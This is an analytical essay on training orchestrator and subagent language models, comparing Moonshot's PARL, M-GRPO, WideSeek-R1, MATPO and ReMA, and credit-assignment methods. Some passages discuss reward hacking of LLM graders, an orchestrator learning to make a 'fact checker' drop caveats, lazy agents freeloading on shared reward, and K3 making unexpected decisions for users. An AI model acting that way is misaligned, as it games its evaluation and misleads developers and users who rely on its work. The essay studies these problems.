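Moonshot also limits the length of a rollout, and measures length in a way that favours parallel work. It divides each rollout into stages. In a stage, the orchestrator acts, usually for one step, by using a tool itself or by starting a group of subagents. If it starts a group, the stage lasts until the slowest subagent has finished. Adding up the stages gives the critical steps:

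critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

Suppose the question about board members covers forty companies and each takes two steps to look up. Leaving aside the final answer, the count depends on how the orchestrator divides the work:

| Division of the work | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone | 80 | 80 |
| Four subagents with ten companies each | 1 + 20 = 21 | 81 |
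| Four subagents with 25, 5, 5 and 5 companies | 1 + 50 = 51 | 81 |
| Eight subagents with five companies each | 1 + 10 = 11 | 81 |
| Four subagents with ten each, and a fifth that repeats ten of them | 1 + 20 = 21 | 101 |

A limit of 30 critical steps would rule out working alone and the lopsided split. It would allow the duplicated work, even though the developer pays for twenty extra steps. Moonshot is right that superfluous subtasks bring little benefit under this measure, but they also add no critical steps unless they make the stage longer.

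Moonshot limits critical steps in both training and evaluation, so the bonuses aren't the orchestrator's only incentive to delegate. Accuracy and the average number of parallel subagents rose together during training, but Moonshot doesn't mark when the bonuses ended. The training curves therefore can't show whether the orchestrator delegated more because that produced better answers, because it earned a bonus, or because it had to finish within the step limit.

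### The swarm against a single agent

*Kimi K2.5* compares Agent Swarm with the same model working alone:

| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| BrowseComp, single agent discards its history when its context fills up | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

WideSearch tasks require a system to collect large sets of facts. Its score, item-level F1, combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found. Moonshot's own test includes web research, bulk downloads, reading more than a hundred documents, and writing texts of over 100,000 words. Moonshot designed those tasks to reward parallel work, so a large gain on them is unsurprising.

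On BrowseComp, a single agent got about four fifths of the swarm's gain without any subagents, by discarding its history and carrying on when it would otherwise have run out of context. In the basic test, Moonshot counts a task as a failure if it overflows K2.5's context window of 256,000 tokens. Each score comes from one run, so chance may account for some of the remaining 3.5 points. Moonshot describes the swarm as a form of context management, because the subagents keep their search histories separate and send the orchestrator only what it needs.

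The swarm was also faster. The single agent needed about 1.8 times a reference duration to reach a WideSearch score of 30%, and more than 7 times to reach 70%. The swarm took between 0.6 and 1.6 times the reference duration throughout, and Moonshot puts the speedup at 3 to 4.5 times. In the K2.5 launch post, Moonshot gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps and infers the time saved from that. Cutting steps may not cut time by the same factor, since one step can take much longer than another. Moonshot also claims in the post that running time fell by 80% on internal tests, which would be a fivefold speedup.

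These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because the single agent has no subagents. The gains combine the effect of having subagents, any extra computing they use, and whatever the orchestrator learned. Measuring the training's contribution would require testing K2.5 with the same delegation tools before and after PARL. Anthropic's research system also beat a single agent by a wide margin, though Anthropic had improved its delegation mainly through prompts.

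Moonshot reports no experiment that trains the subagents, removes either bonus, keeps the bonuses at full weight, or limits total steps instead of critical steps. Zhang judges that Moonshot has published too little about the optimiser, the data and experiments of this kind for others to reproduce PARL.

### What a fixed subagent still guarantees

A fixed subagent's component specification still applies after the orchestrator is trained, because the same test prompts should give the subagent about the same results as before. Keeping the subagent fixed also makes the two models less likely to develop a shorthand that only they understand than if they trained together, because the orchestrator has to write briefs that an unchanged model can follow.

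But the briefs can still drift from those in the test, and in Agent Swarm the orchestrator even writes the system prompt that defines a subagent's role. Moonshot's diagram of the system includes a "Fact Checker" role, but no term in the reward measures whether that subagent checks facts. If right answers become more frequent when the orchestrator tells the fact checker to give one confident name and no caveats, the orchestrator can learn to give that instruction. The subagent will probably comply, because it already follows instructions. It would then no longer do the job its name describes, even though its weights haven't changed.

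A tester therefore has to sample the orchestrator's actual briefs, which can vary a lot within one task. In an example from *Kimi K2.5*, a user asks for a web page about 32 video files that record 24 hours of a video game. The orchestrator asks each of 32 subagents to analyze one file. Later it starts nine more to cut short clips, and the brief shown gives the source file, the start and end times, and the command to run. Anyone can check a clip against such a brief, but judging an analysis requires knowing what happens in the video. The orchestrator was also partly following instructions when it delegated, since its reasoning cites an instruction file that told it to use subagents for large videos.

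The specification also no longer holds if the developer replaces the fixed checkpoint. Moonshot released one finished K2.5 model and calls the subagents in its tests "K2.5-based", without specifying whether they ran on the finished weights or on the earlier checkpoint. If the finished model is used for both roles, the orchestrator is assigning subtasks to a model it never trained with. It may have learned to spell out steps that the earlier checkpoint tended to skip, or to keep subtasks small enough for that checkpoint to complete.

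The finished model may also behave differently as a subagent, because training it as the orchestrator changed the weights it uses to write reports. Practice at delegating might help it understand the briefs it receives, or make it less inclined to do long searches itself. The PARL reward doesn't measure either effect, because Moonshot computed it with the old checkpoint as the subagent. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead updates both roles together from complete rollouts.

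A developer can keep using the old checkpoint as the subagent, but this means running two large models. Retesting the finished model as a subagent takes fewer resources, but the orchestrator would still write briefs suited to the old checkpoint. The developer could also periodically copy the new weights into the subagents and continue training. The orchestrator would then adapt to the new subagents, but each copy would bring back some of the instability that Moonshot wanted to avoid.

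### Later Kimi models and other developers

Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* page again names PARL as the training method for the next version, Kimi K2.6. PARL kept the subagents fixed in K2.5, so it probably did in K2.6 as well. The maximum size grew from 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the main agent oversees just 15 steps, so the role that Moonshot trains does very little of the work directly.

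The evidence is less clear for Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026. The launch post (Kimi, 2026) mentions an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events that used more than twenty subagents at once, but doesn't explain how the model learned to direct them. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks without mentioning orchestrators or subagents.

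Two outside summaries of that report give more detail about the training but don't mention PARL. Diogenes / Oratis's *Kimi K3* describes nine expert models, one for each combination of domain and reasoning effort. Moonshot then distilled them into a single model by training it to imitate them all. arxiviq's *Kimi K3* gives a similar account, in which the single model writes its own text and gets a reward based on how the relevant expert rates it.

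Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm* directs users to a K3 Swarm model and still names PARL as the training method. But it repeats the story and figures from the K2.6 page, so Moonshot may have reused the old description. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights but not all of the training data, reward models and training pipeline. The public release therefore isn't enough to determine whether Moonshot trained K3 with PARL. If a single distilled K3 model now serves as both orchestrator and subagent, the results of tests on an earlier fixed subagent would not apply to it.

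Moonshot also warns that K3 can be too proactive. When a user's intent is ambiguous, K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user, and Moonshot advises developers to set explicit limits in the system prompt. If the K3 swarm works like the K2.5 one, the orchestrator writes the subagents' system prompts, so each subagent's limits depend on what the orchestrator has learned to write.

Zhang calls PARL the clearest published example of its kind of reward, but even its description leaves out the weights and the ablations. Anthropic's account of its research system covers prompts, tools and evaluation, and names the model in each role, but doesn't describe training Claude for those roles. *Kimi K2.5* includes scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but doesn't describe how those companies train for delegation. OpenAI and Google may disclose this elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored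 77.9% on BrowseComp, almost the same as the swarm. We can't tell from that score whether Moonshot's method has any advantage over OpenAI's without knowing whether GPT-5.2 Pro used subagents and how OpenAI trained it to search.

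## M-GRPO, where planner and worker are trained together

Moonshot kept Kimi's subagents fixed partly because it considered joint training unstable. In November 2025, Hong and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained the orchestrator and subagents together and compared the result with training the orchestrator alone. They call their method M-GRPO, for multi-agent GRPO.

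The system has one orchestrator and one subagent, both starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The orchestrator plans, writes the answer and can use a tool for logic and mathematics. Only the subagent can search the web and open pages. In one rollout, the orchestrator can call the subagent several times, with a different brief each time.

### Evening out the number of runs

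Every rollout contains one orchestrator run and an unpredictable number of subagent runs. To keep batches a fixed size, Hong and colleagues set the number of subagent runs per rollout at eight, because about 99% of rollouts have no more than that. If a rollout has fewer, they copy randomly chosen runs until there are eight, and if it has more, they drop the excess at random. Each question gets eight rollouts, so the orchestrator learns from 8 runs and the subagent from 64.

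Copying or dropping subagent runs so that every rollout has the same number gives each rollout equal influence on the subagent. Without this matching, a rollout with eight subagent runs would count eight times as much as a rollout with one. But copying adds no new information, and a dropped run may be the one that found the answer. The version with matching earned higher rewards in training than an earlier version without it. The earlier version also learned from text generated by older weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching.

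M-GRPO calculates advantages separately for the two models. It compares each orchestrator run with the other orchestrator runs on the same question, and each subagent run with all 64 subagent runs. GRPO normally compares attempts at one task, so a low score suggests worse work. The 64 subagent runs come from one user question but follow many briefs. For the question about technology companies' boards, the subagent might look up one company that lists its directors on a single page and another that has just merged. If it scores lower on the merged company, part of its negative advantage reflects the harder brief.

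The larger number of subagent runs may also cause problems in training. In the workflows that Zeng and colleagues trained with separate adapters, three workers shared one adapter. Each worker's text produced its own update, so the shared adapter changed three times for every change to the orchestrator's. In the larger models, accuracy on mathematics peaked and then fell as the workers' output became more random. When the researchers merged the three updates into one in one such system, it learned just as fast and its accuracy didn't decline, even in a longer run. M-GRPO could have the same problem if the subagent's server makes many more updates than the orchestrator's.

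### A reward that blends outcome and process

The two models in M-GRPO have different rewards:

orchestrator's reward = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × correct final answer

subagent's reward = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × correct final answer + 0.5 × grade for the subtask

Either reward drops to zero if the output has an invalid format. The subagent's correctness term is the orchestrator's score, copied to every subagent run in the rollout. The last term is a language model's grade of how well the subagent carried out its subtask. M-GRPO therefore combines an outcome reward with process supervision at the level of whole subtasks.

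Hong and colleagues don't state the range of the grade. If it runs from 0 to 1, a subagent with a grade of 0.8 in a rollout that ends in a wrong answer earns 0.1 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.5. A subagent with a grade of only 0.2 in a successful rollout earns more, 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6. To earn more than a subagent in a successful rollout, a subagent in a failed one needs a grade more than 0.8 higher.

Suppose again that one of four rollouts succeeds and that each has three subagent runs, with grades of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Ignoring the copied runs, the average reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.21:

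| Final answer | Grade for the subtask | Reward | Advantage in M-GRPO | Advantage with shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 0.90 | 2.12 | 1.73 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.20 | −1.18 | −0.58 |

With the blended reward, a good search gets a small positive advantage even if the orchestrator wastes it. But a poor search in the successful rollout still gets an advantage three times as large.

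Hong and colleagues call the balance between the 0.4 and 0.5 weights crucial. If the final answer counts for too much, a subagent that did well loses reward because the orchestrator failed elsewhere, which makes the updates noisy. If the grade counts for too much, subagents can learn to raise it in ways that don't help the final answer. Both concerns are reasonable, but the paper reports no experiments with other weights. Zhang classifies fifteen works in a curated collection as using hybrid rewards and ten as using shared rewards, and calls the choice of weights an open question.

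How much each term matters depends on its weight, how much it varies, and how much a subagent can influence it. In the example, the final answer accounts for two thirds of the variance in rewards, despite its smaller weight, because it is either 0 or 1 while the grades vary less. But suppose a subagent could raise its grade by 0.2 with a longer report, which would add 0.1 to its reward. The longer report would lower its expected reward only if it reduced the chance of a right final answer by more than 25 percentage points, and few subagents have that much influence when several contribute to an answer. A subagent's incentive may therefore come mostly from the grade, even if most of the noise in its reward comes from the final answer.

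When every rollout gives a wrong answer in a valid format, the orchestrator earns the same reward each time and learns nothing. The subagent's rewards still differ because its runs receive different grades, and dividing by the standard deviation turns grades of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 into advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Such groups were probably common early on, because Hong and colleagues chose training questions that the system seldom answered correctly before training. In those groups, the subagent learned only from a language model's judgement, which carries the risk of reward hacking that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

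The grade restores some of the direct feedback that shared credit removes, because half of the subagent's reward now depends on doing the subtask well. But the grader's criteria then serve as the subagent's specification, whatever its written description says. A developer could plot the grades separately during training to see whether the subagent was getting better at its subtasks as the final answers improved. The paper's learning curves show only total reward.

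### Joint, orchestrator-only and single-agent training

Hong and colleagues trained the models in two stages, first on easy synthetic questions to teach them the required formats, then on harder ones to give them practice at working together. In the orchestrator-only version, the subagent's weights were frozen during the second stage. This version started that stage from the same checkpoint as the joint version, so its subagent had already had some training.

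The researchers tested each version every 25 steps on GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch (open-ended search tasks) and WebWalkerQA (which requires navigating websites). Joint training stayed ahead of orchestrator-only training on all three benchmarks throughout the second stage. On the training questions, joint training earned the highest reward, followed by orchestrator-only training and then the single agent, which did its own searching with all of the subagent's tools.

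The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper shows its results as curves, without a table of scores. Each point on the benchmark curves averages three test runs, which reduces random variation from testing but not from training. The multi-agent system also used 64 GPUs, compared with 32 for the single agent, so extra compute may explain some of its lead. This matters less when comparing the two multi-agent versions, since a frozen subagent still needs hardware to run.

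Two case studies in the appendix are meant to show what the system learned. In one, a puzzle about a missing piece of a Rubik's cube, the untrained orchestrator twice sent the subagent to search the web. After training, it used the reasoning tool twice and called the subagent once, to check basic facts. Training the orchestrator alone could have produced the same change.

The other case is a question about the zip codes of places where the US Geological Survey had found the fish from *Finding Nemo* as a non-native species before 2020. The system gave the wrong code before training and the right one afterwards. Hong and colleagues attribute the improvement to a clearer brief, which added that pet owners had released the fish. But the old brief had already given the species, the source and the date, and had asked for zip codes, while the new one left out the species' name and the zip codes.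 It's at least as likely that the subagent had become better at handling a vague brief.

### One model in both roles

MATPO, the shared-credit method that Mo and colleagues published a month earlier, uses one model in both roles and doesn't grade subtasks. Its test scores averaged 18% higher than those of the same model trained as a single agent. Its training was also more stable, since the single agent got worse on GAIA-text and FRAMES after 120 training steps while MATPO kept improving. Mo and colleagues attribute the single agent's decline to missing and noisy search results, which an orchestrator can get around by assigning another search. This is some evidence against Moonshot's concern about instability, although MATPO wasn't compared with a version whose subagents stayed fixed.

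In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used shared credit for filling in large tables, typically about thirty rows by six columns. A single model with 4 billion parameters plays both orchestrator and subagent. The orchestrator can start up to ten subagents at a time, for up to ten turns, and delegation is its only tool. Half of the training questions were table tasks, and half were ordinary questions with a single answer.

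For a table, the main part of the reward is item F1, which compares the cells with a reference table. The system also gets 0.1 for a valid format and 0.05 for using a browsing tool at least once, and it loses up to 0.1 for an overlong response. This outcome reward is more informative than a right-or-wrong score. If one of ten subagents gets its three rows out of thirty wrong, the reward falls by roughly a tenth instead of dropping to zero. All ten subagents still share that loss, including the nine whose rows were correct.

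Xu and colleagues built the reference tables by having another model, Gemini 3 Pro, answer each question twice, and kept the tasks where the two answers agreed on at least 90% of the cells. That removes many random errors, but a mistake that Gemini makes both times becomes part of the target.

WideSeek-R1 averages the update over the agents in each rollout. Otherwise, a successful rollout with 20 agents would count five times as much as one with 4, and training could favour creating subagents that add nothing to the answer. M-GRPO also gives rollouts equal influence, but it does so by copying and dropping subagent runs, whereas averaging keeps them all.

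The researchers also make one exception to shared credit. If the final answer has a valid format, they leave out any run that exceeded its context window or turn limit. A subagent that failed in this way therefore gets neither reward for its teammates' success nor blame when the final answer is wrong but properly formatted. LEAD-RL later tested a broader kind of filtering.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that shared credit can't distinguish a bad plan from a badly executed one. They accept this because they fear more complicated credit rules would invite reward hacking. *Who Deserves the Reward?* instead estimates each agent's contribution.

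The results on WideSearch, in per cent, come from four attempts at each of 200 tasks:

| System | Item F1 | Row F1 | Tables entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, base model | 20.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Single agent, trained | 28.1 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Orchestrator and subagents, base model | 31.2 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Orchestrator and subagents, jointly trained | 40.0 | 15.3 | 0.4 |

Row F1 counts a row only if the whole row matches. The jointly trained system's item F1 was close to the 41.3% scored by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model working alone. But DeepSeek-R1 had a higher row F1, at 20.7%.

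Much of the multi-agent system's lead over the trained single agent may come from doing more work. After training, the multi-agent system made about 84 searches and opened 74 pages per task, while the single agent made fewer than 4 searches and opened about 5 pages. The single agent used only 7 turns on average, although it was allowed up to 50.

### The case for co-adaptation

Co-adaptation means that the orchestrator and the subagent each learn to suit the other. The orchestrator might learn which details this subagent tends to miss and put them in the brief, and the subagent might learn which facts this orchestrator needs in a report.

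M-GRPO's lead over orchestrator-only training could come from co-adaptation, but it could also come from the subagent simply becoming a better searcher. To test this, researchers could train the subagent only on its own grades, using briefs from a fixed orchestrator, and then pair it with a trained orchestrator. If the jointly trained pair still did better, its advantage would be harder to explain without co-adaptation. None of the three studies includes this comparison.

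Xu and colleagues tested all four combinations of their trained model and the original Qwen3-4B in the two roles. Using the trained model for only the orchestrator or only the subagents raised item F1 by similar amounts, and using it for both raised it further. They call this synergy and conclude that joint optimisation is necessary for the best performance. But two independent improvements would also add up. Synergy would require the combined gain to be larger than the sum of the separate gains, which they don't claim.

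On WideSearch, training raised item F1 by 8.0 points for the single agent and 8.8 points for the multi-agent system. If joint training had taught the two roles much about working together, the multi-agent system should have gained considerably more. It did gain more in row F1, which rose by 6.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the single agent. On seven ordinary question-answering tests, however, training raised the average by 8.7 points for the single agent and 7.7 for the multi-agent system. On this evidence, most of the improvement comes from general skill at searching and answering, and co-adaptation may add something on tasks that need many complete rows.

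The effect of adding subagents is better evidence for joint training. With the original model in both roles, item F1 fell when the number of parallel subagents reached ten, but with the trained model it kept rising. Xu and colleagues suggest that conflicting reports overwhelmed the untrained orchestrator. Training may have made the orchestrator better at reconciling reports, made the reports more consistent, or both.

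In most of the workflows Zeng and colleagues studied, joint training did no better than training one model alone and using it in every role. To test whether shared credit was holding the workers back, they took a workflow where three workers answer the same question and another agent combines the answers, and rewarded each worker for its own answer. The workers still ended up less accurate than the model trained alone, though shared credit had widened the gap late in training. Better credit assignment may therefore not be enough to make joint training worthwhile for tasks that a single model can practise in full.

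That result may not carry over to web research, because the models in that experiment had no tools, and a model trained alone gets no practice at writing a brief or reading ten reports. Even without co-adaptation, joint training also removes the need to invent subtasks, because the subagent trains on briefs that a real orchestrator wrote.

### What sharing weights changes

Hong and colleagues used separate models for the orchestrator and subagents so that each could specialise, and each model is updated only on text from its own role. In WideSeek-R1, text from both roles updates the same model, and most of it comes from subagents. After training, the system used about 14 subagents per task, so averaging over the agents gives the orchestrator's run about one fifteenth of the weight in the update. Its influence may be larger than that, because Zeng and colleagues found that short outputs affect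 a shared model more than in proportion to their number.

WideSeek-R1 nevertheless improved in both roles, so a shared model can learn two jobs. Some of what it learns, such as judging whether a source answers a question, is probably useful in both. Mo and colleagues wanted to know whether experience in several roles benefits a model, but comparing it with a single-agent baseline can't show this. Testing it would require comparing shared and separate models on the same research tasks, with the same credit rule and computing budget. M-GRPO and WideSeek-R1 differ in all three, so their results don't show whether experience in several roles helps.

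Separate models make it easier to find the cause of a change. If M-GRPO's answers get worse after an update, a developer can restore the old subagent, keep the new orchestrator and see whether the problem disappears. With a shared model, this requires running two saved versions at once. The role-swapping experiment used this approach. The trained subagents worked well with the original model as orchestrator, which suggested that their skill didn't depend on conventions shared only with the trained orchestrator. But the original model is closely related to the trained one, so an orchestrator from another developer would be a harder test.

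Tools and prompts can give agents separate roles even when they share weights. In WideSeek-R1, the orchestrator can't search, and subagents can't start subagents of their own, which Xu and colleagues disabled because it made training unstable. Each subagent sees only its own subtask, so a tester can run it by giving it only a subtask.

MATPO's subagent is less independent. Mo and colleagues include the user's question in its prompt and ask it to end its report with a section on how its findings contribute to the main task and what the orchestrator should consider next. This improves on the raw output, which sometimes ended in an unfinished tool call, but it also gives the subagent a part in planning. Testing this subagent alone requires a main question as well as a subtask, and the same subtask may produce a different report when the main question changes.

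## Lazy agents and methods for estimating each agent's contribution

When two agents share a reward, one can leave the work to the other and still receive the reward. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained two agents, a planner and a reasoner, on mathematics problems. The planner breaks a problem into steps and comments on progress, much as an orchestrator does. The reasoner is supposed to carry out the steps and write the final answer. A later study found that training had taught the reasoner to contribute almost nothing.

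### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

In the simpler version of ReMA, the planner writes one plan and the reasoner writes one solution. The agents have separate weights, and training updates one while the other stays fixed. On seven mathematics tests, this raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.24% to 53.09%. Training the same model to work alone with reinforcement learning raised the average to only 50.48%.

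In the longer version, the agents share one set of weights and take turns for several rounds, and every turn in a rollout gets the same advantage. This version improved too, but Wan and colleagues found it very sensitive to its settings. Under some limits on the number and length of turns, the model filled a turn with repetition or began returning empty responses after a few turns. Planners can also become idle. In another experiment, the planner could split a problem, simplify it or add nothing. A 1-billion-parameter planner soon settled on adding nothing, which avoided penalties for badly formatted plans, while an 8-billion-parameter planner adjusted its choice to the problem's difficulty.

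Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the longer version in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (this is not the Zhang who wrote the survey). They called an agent lazy if it contributes only trivially. In one of their examples, the task was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner did the whole calculation itself, overlooked the second E, and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner returned a blank, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoner repeated 2,520 as the final answer.

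To measure laziness, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one agent's turn and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant that the blocked turn had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

A reasoner's influence doesn't measure its usefulness, since it may change little when it confirms a correct plan and a lot when it derails one. It is unclear from the accuracy figures whether laziness did harm. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the trained pair 74.4%, a difference of three problems. The score rose to 75.6% with prompts that told the planner to leave the calculation to the reasoner and told the reasoner never to return a blank. The pair's reward collapsed to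 zero after about 150 training steps, which is a clearer sign of trouble.

### A suspected cause and a remedy

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lazy behavior to a term in ReMA's training objective that divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in its rollout. The term is meant to stop long rollouts from dominating the update. Suppose two successful rollouts begin the same way, but one ends after two turns in total and the other after six. If both have an advantage of 1, each turn in the short rollout gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn in the long one gets 1/6. Training therefore reinforces the choice that led to the short rollout three times as strongly. In the first 20 training steps, rollouts with blank or copied turns were shorter than the others.

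But the division strengthens penalties as well as rewards. Zhang and colleagues write that when both rollouts fail, the shorter one is penalized less, but their formula gives it a penalty three times as large. If lazy and diligent rollouts succeed equally often, the larger rewards and larger penalties cancel out on average. The division can speed up a move towards laziness when lazy rollouts are already doing better, and it makes the updates from short rollouts more erratic, but it doesn't explain why training would favor laziness to begin with. A simpler explanation is that the planner can do the calculation itself. Once it does, a blank from the reasoner rarely changes the answer, so the reasoner earns about the same reward whether or not it writes anything.

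The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, has three parts. It drops the division by the number of turns. It adds a bonus for influence, which it estimates by removing a turn from the history and measuring how the probability of the next turn changes. Because a single estimate depends heavily on wording, it averages the estimates over turns that express nearly the same idea in different rollouts. Finally, it lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding the earlier work makes a right final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable. The influence and restart terms each have a weight of 0.1.

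The table gives average scores, in per cent, on the seven mathematics tests:

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Single agent, trained | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion parameters | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

Two agents outperformed a single agent at every model size with the remedy, but did worse than a single agent without it. On OlympiadBench, a test of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter system scored 52.34%. The score fell to 47.85% when the researchers kept the division by the number of turns, to 45.31% without the influence bonus, and to 50.58% without restarts.

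The comparison with ReMA is uncertain. Four of the seven scores that Zhang and colleagues list for the 7-billion-parameter ReMA system are identical to those Wan and colleagues had published for a simpler version. In that version, each agent writes only once, so there is no division by the number of turns. Wan and colleagues also trained it on a different set of problems. If Zhang and colleagues reused those scores, part of the gap comes from the training data.

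Zhang and colleagues also tried process supervision, with a separate model scoring every turn, but training collapsed within about 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking. According to their formula, however, they added the score to the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the text, not to the advantage. There it mainly affects which updates are clipped, so the collapse is little evidence about whether rewarding good turns works.

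### Why shared credit is noisy

Shared credit can reinforce a blank turn or a bad report whenever the rollout succeeds, but this doesn't mean that it teaches the wrong thing on average. Leaving aside clipping and the division by the standard deviation, the update for agent k is

g_k = (R − b) × ∇ log π_k(y_k)

where R is the team's reward, b is the average reward, y_k is the text the agent wrote, and ∇ log π_k(y_k) is the change in weights that makes this text more likely. The other agents' work varies from rollout to rollout. Averaging over that variation replaces R with the expected reward when agent k writes y_k. The average update is therefore the gradient of the team's expected reward with respect to agent k's weights. In statistical terms, shared credit gives an unbiased estimate of that gradient.

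Suppose a subagent writes good and bad reports equally often, and the team succeeds 60% of the time after a good report and 40% after a bad one. The average reward is 0.5, so a bad report gets an advantage of 0.5 when the team succeeds and −0.5 when it fails, which averages to −0.1. Reinforcing a bad report because the team succeeded is a sampling error that averages out over more rollouts. But each individual advantage is five times as large as the average, so it takes about 100 bad reports to bring the typical error down to half the size of that average. If the success rates were 51% and 49% instead, it would take about 10,000.

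The noise in each agent's update grows with the number of agents. In the simplest case, the reward is a sum of n independent contributions, each with variance v. The reward then has a variance of n × v, of which v comes from agent k's own work and the remaining (n − 1) × v is noise in its update. With 4 agents, three quarters of the variance is noise, and with 100 agents, 99% is. The number of rollouts needed for a given precision rises roughly in proportion to n. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward can't exceed 0.25, but adding agents tends to shrink the difference that each one makes, which has the same effect on the number of rollouts.

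Zhang's survey makes a similar argument about rollout length, though without a proof. It calls the problem credit diffusion and notes that academic methods mostly train on rollouts of at most about a hundred steps, while Kimi's reported rollouts run to thousands. Published results may therefore overestimate how well credit assignment works at the scale of deployed systems.

More data can remove noise from the gradient estimate, but it may not stop an agent from being lazy. If the team succeeds just as often when the reasoner returns a blank, the true gradient doesn't push the reasoner toward contributing or away from it. An influence bonus adds a push toward contributing, but it does so by rewarding participation, which is a different goal from getting the right answer.

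### Comparing a team with and without an agent

Researchers met the problem of shared credit long before language models, in teams of simple learning programs. One solution is the difference reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without the agent:

D_k = R(whole team) − R(team without agent k)

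The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent k wrote, so the average update points in the same direction as under shared credit. Noise common to both terms cancels out. For example, if another subagent's mistake makes the team fail with or without agent k, both terms are 0 and agent k gets no blame. This only works if the agents that acted after agent k are rerun without its output. If a developer deletes a report but keeps the follow-up searches it prompted, the subtracted term still includes some of the report's effect.

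Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, compares an agent's action with its usual behavior instead of with its absence. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

A_k = Q(s, a) − Σ π_k(a′ | o_k) × Q(s, a with a′ in place of a_k)

Here s is the situation, a is the set of actions the agents took, and o_k is what agent k observed. Q is a critic, a separate model trained to predict the team's reward. The sum covers every action a′ agent k could have taken, with each weighted by its probability and the other agents' actions held fixed. Suppose a good report gives the team a 90% chance of success, a poor one gives 50%, and the subagent writes the good one three quarters of the time. The baseline is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the good report gets an advantage of 0.1 and the poor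 one −0.3.

The original paper, *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), tested COMA on controlling units in StarCraft. COMA learned faster and achieved better final results than comparable methods, but the paper predicted that critics would be harder to train with many agents. Language models add two difficulties. First, the reports a subagent might write are too numerous to list, whereas a game unit chooses from a short list of actions. Second, the orchestrator writes its answer in response to the report, so it makes little sense to hold the other agents' actions fixed while varying the report.

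Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide a team's result among its members. Each member's value is how much the result improves when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. For example, an orchestrator might have two subagents, A and B, and succeed 20% of the time with neither, 50% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 90% with both.

| | Subagent A | Subagent B | Total |
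|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | |
| Gain from joining second | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | |
| Difference credit | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Shapley credit | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

A subagent's difference credit is the gain in success rate when it joins last. The two subagents' difference credits add up to 1.0, although together they raise the success rate by only 0.7, because each subagent is credited with the full benefit of their combination. Shapley credit splits that benefit between them, so their credits add up to 0.7.

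Difference credit and Shapley credit disagree more sharply about duplicated work. If both subagents find the same decisive document and either copy is enough, removing one subagent changes nothing, so each gets a difference credit of zero. If the team would certainly have failed without the document, each gets a Shapley credit of 0.5. The Shapley result seems better for dividing a bonus fairly, but the zero is informative for training because the second search was redundant.

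Shapley credit also changes what an agent learns to do. A third of A's credit in the table (0.15 of 0.45) comes from a team without B, so training on it would partly reward A for being useful when B is missing, which never happens in a system that always runs both subagents. Difference credit leaves the team's goal unchanged, so it is safer when the aim is only to reduce noise.

With 100 subagents, difference credit takes 100 reruns per rollout, each leaving out a different subagent. Exact Shapley credit requires a result for every possible subset of the subagents, and there are 2^100 of these, about 1.3 × 10^30. A developer can estimate Shapley credit by adding subagents one at a time in random orders, but each order takes about 100 runs, so 50 orders take about 5,000.

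These counts assume one run per team. A single run shows only whether the answer was right, so estimating a success rate such as 0.9 or 0.5 takes many runs. Even after 100 runs, an estimated rate near 0.5 has a typical error of 5 percentage points, and difference credit would take 10,000 reruns at that precision. Training can tolerate rougher estimates because their errors also average out over many rollouts. But reruns are worthwhile only if they reduce the noise more than using the same computing power for additional ordinary rollouts would.

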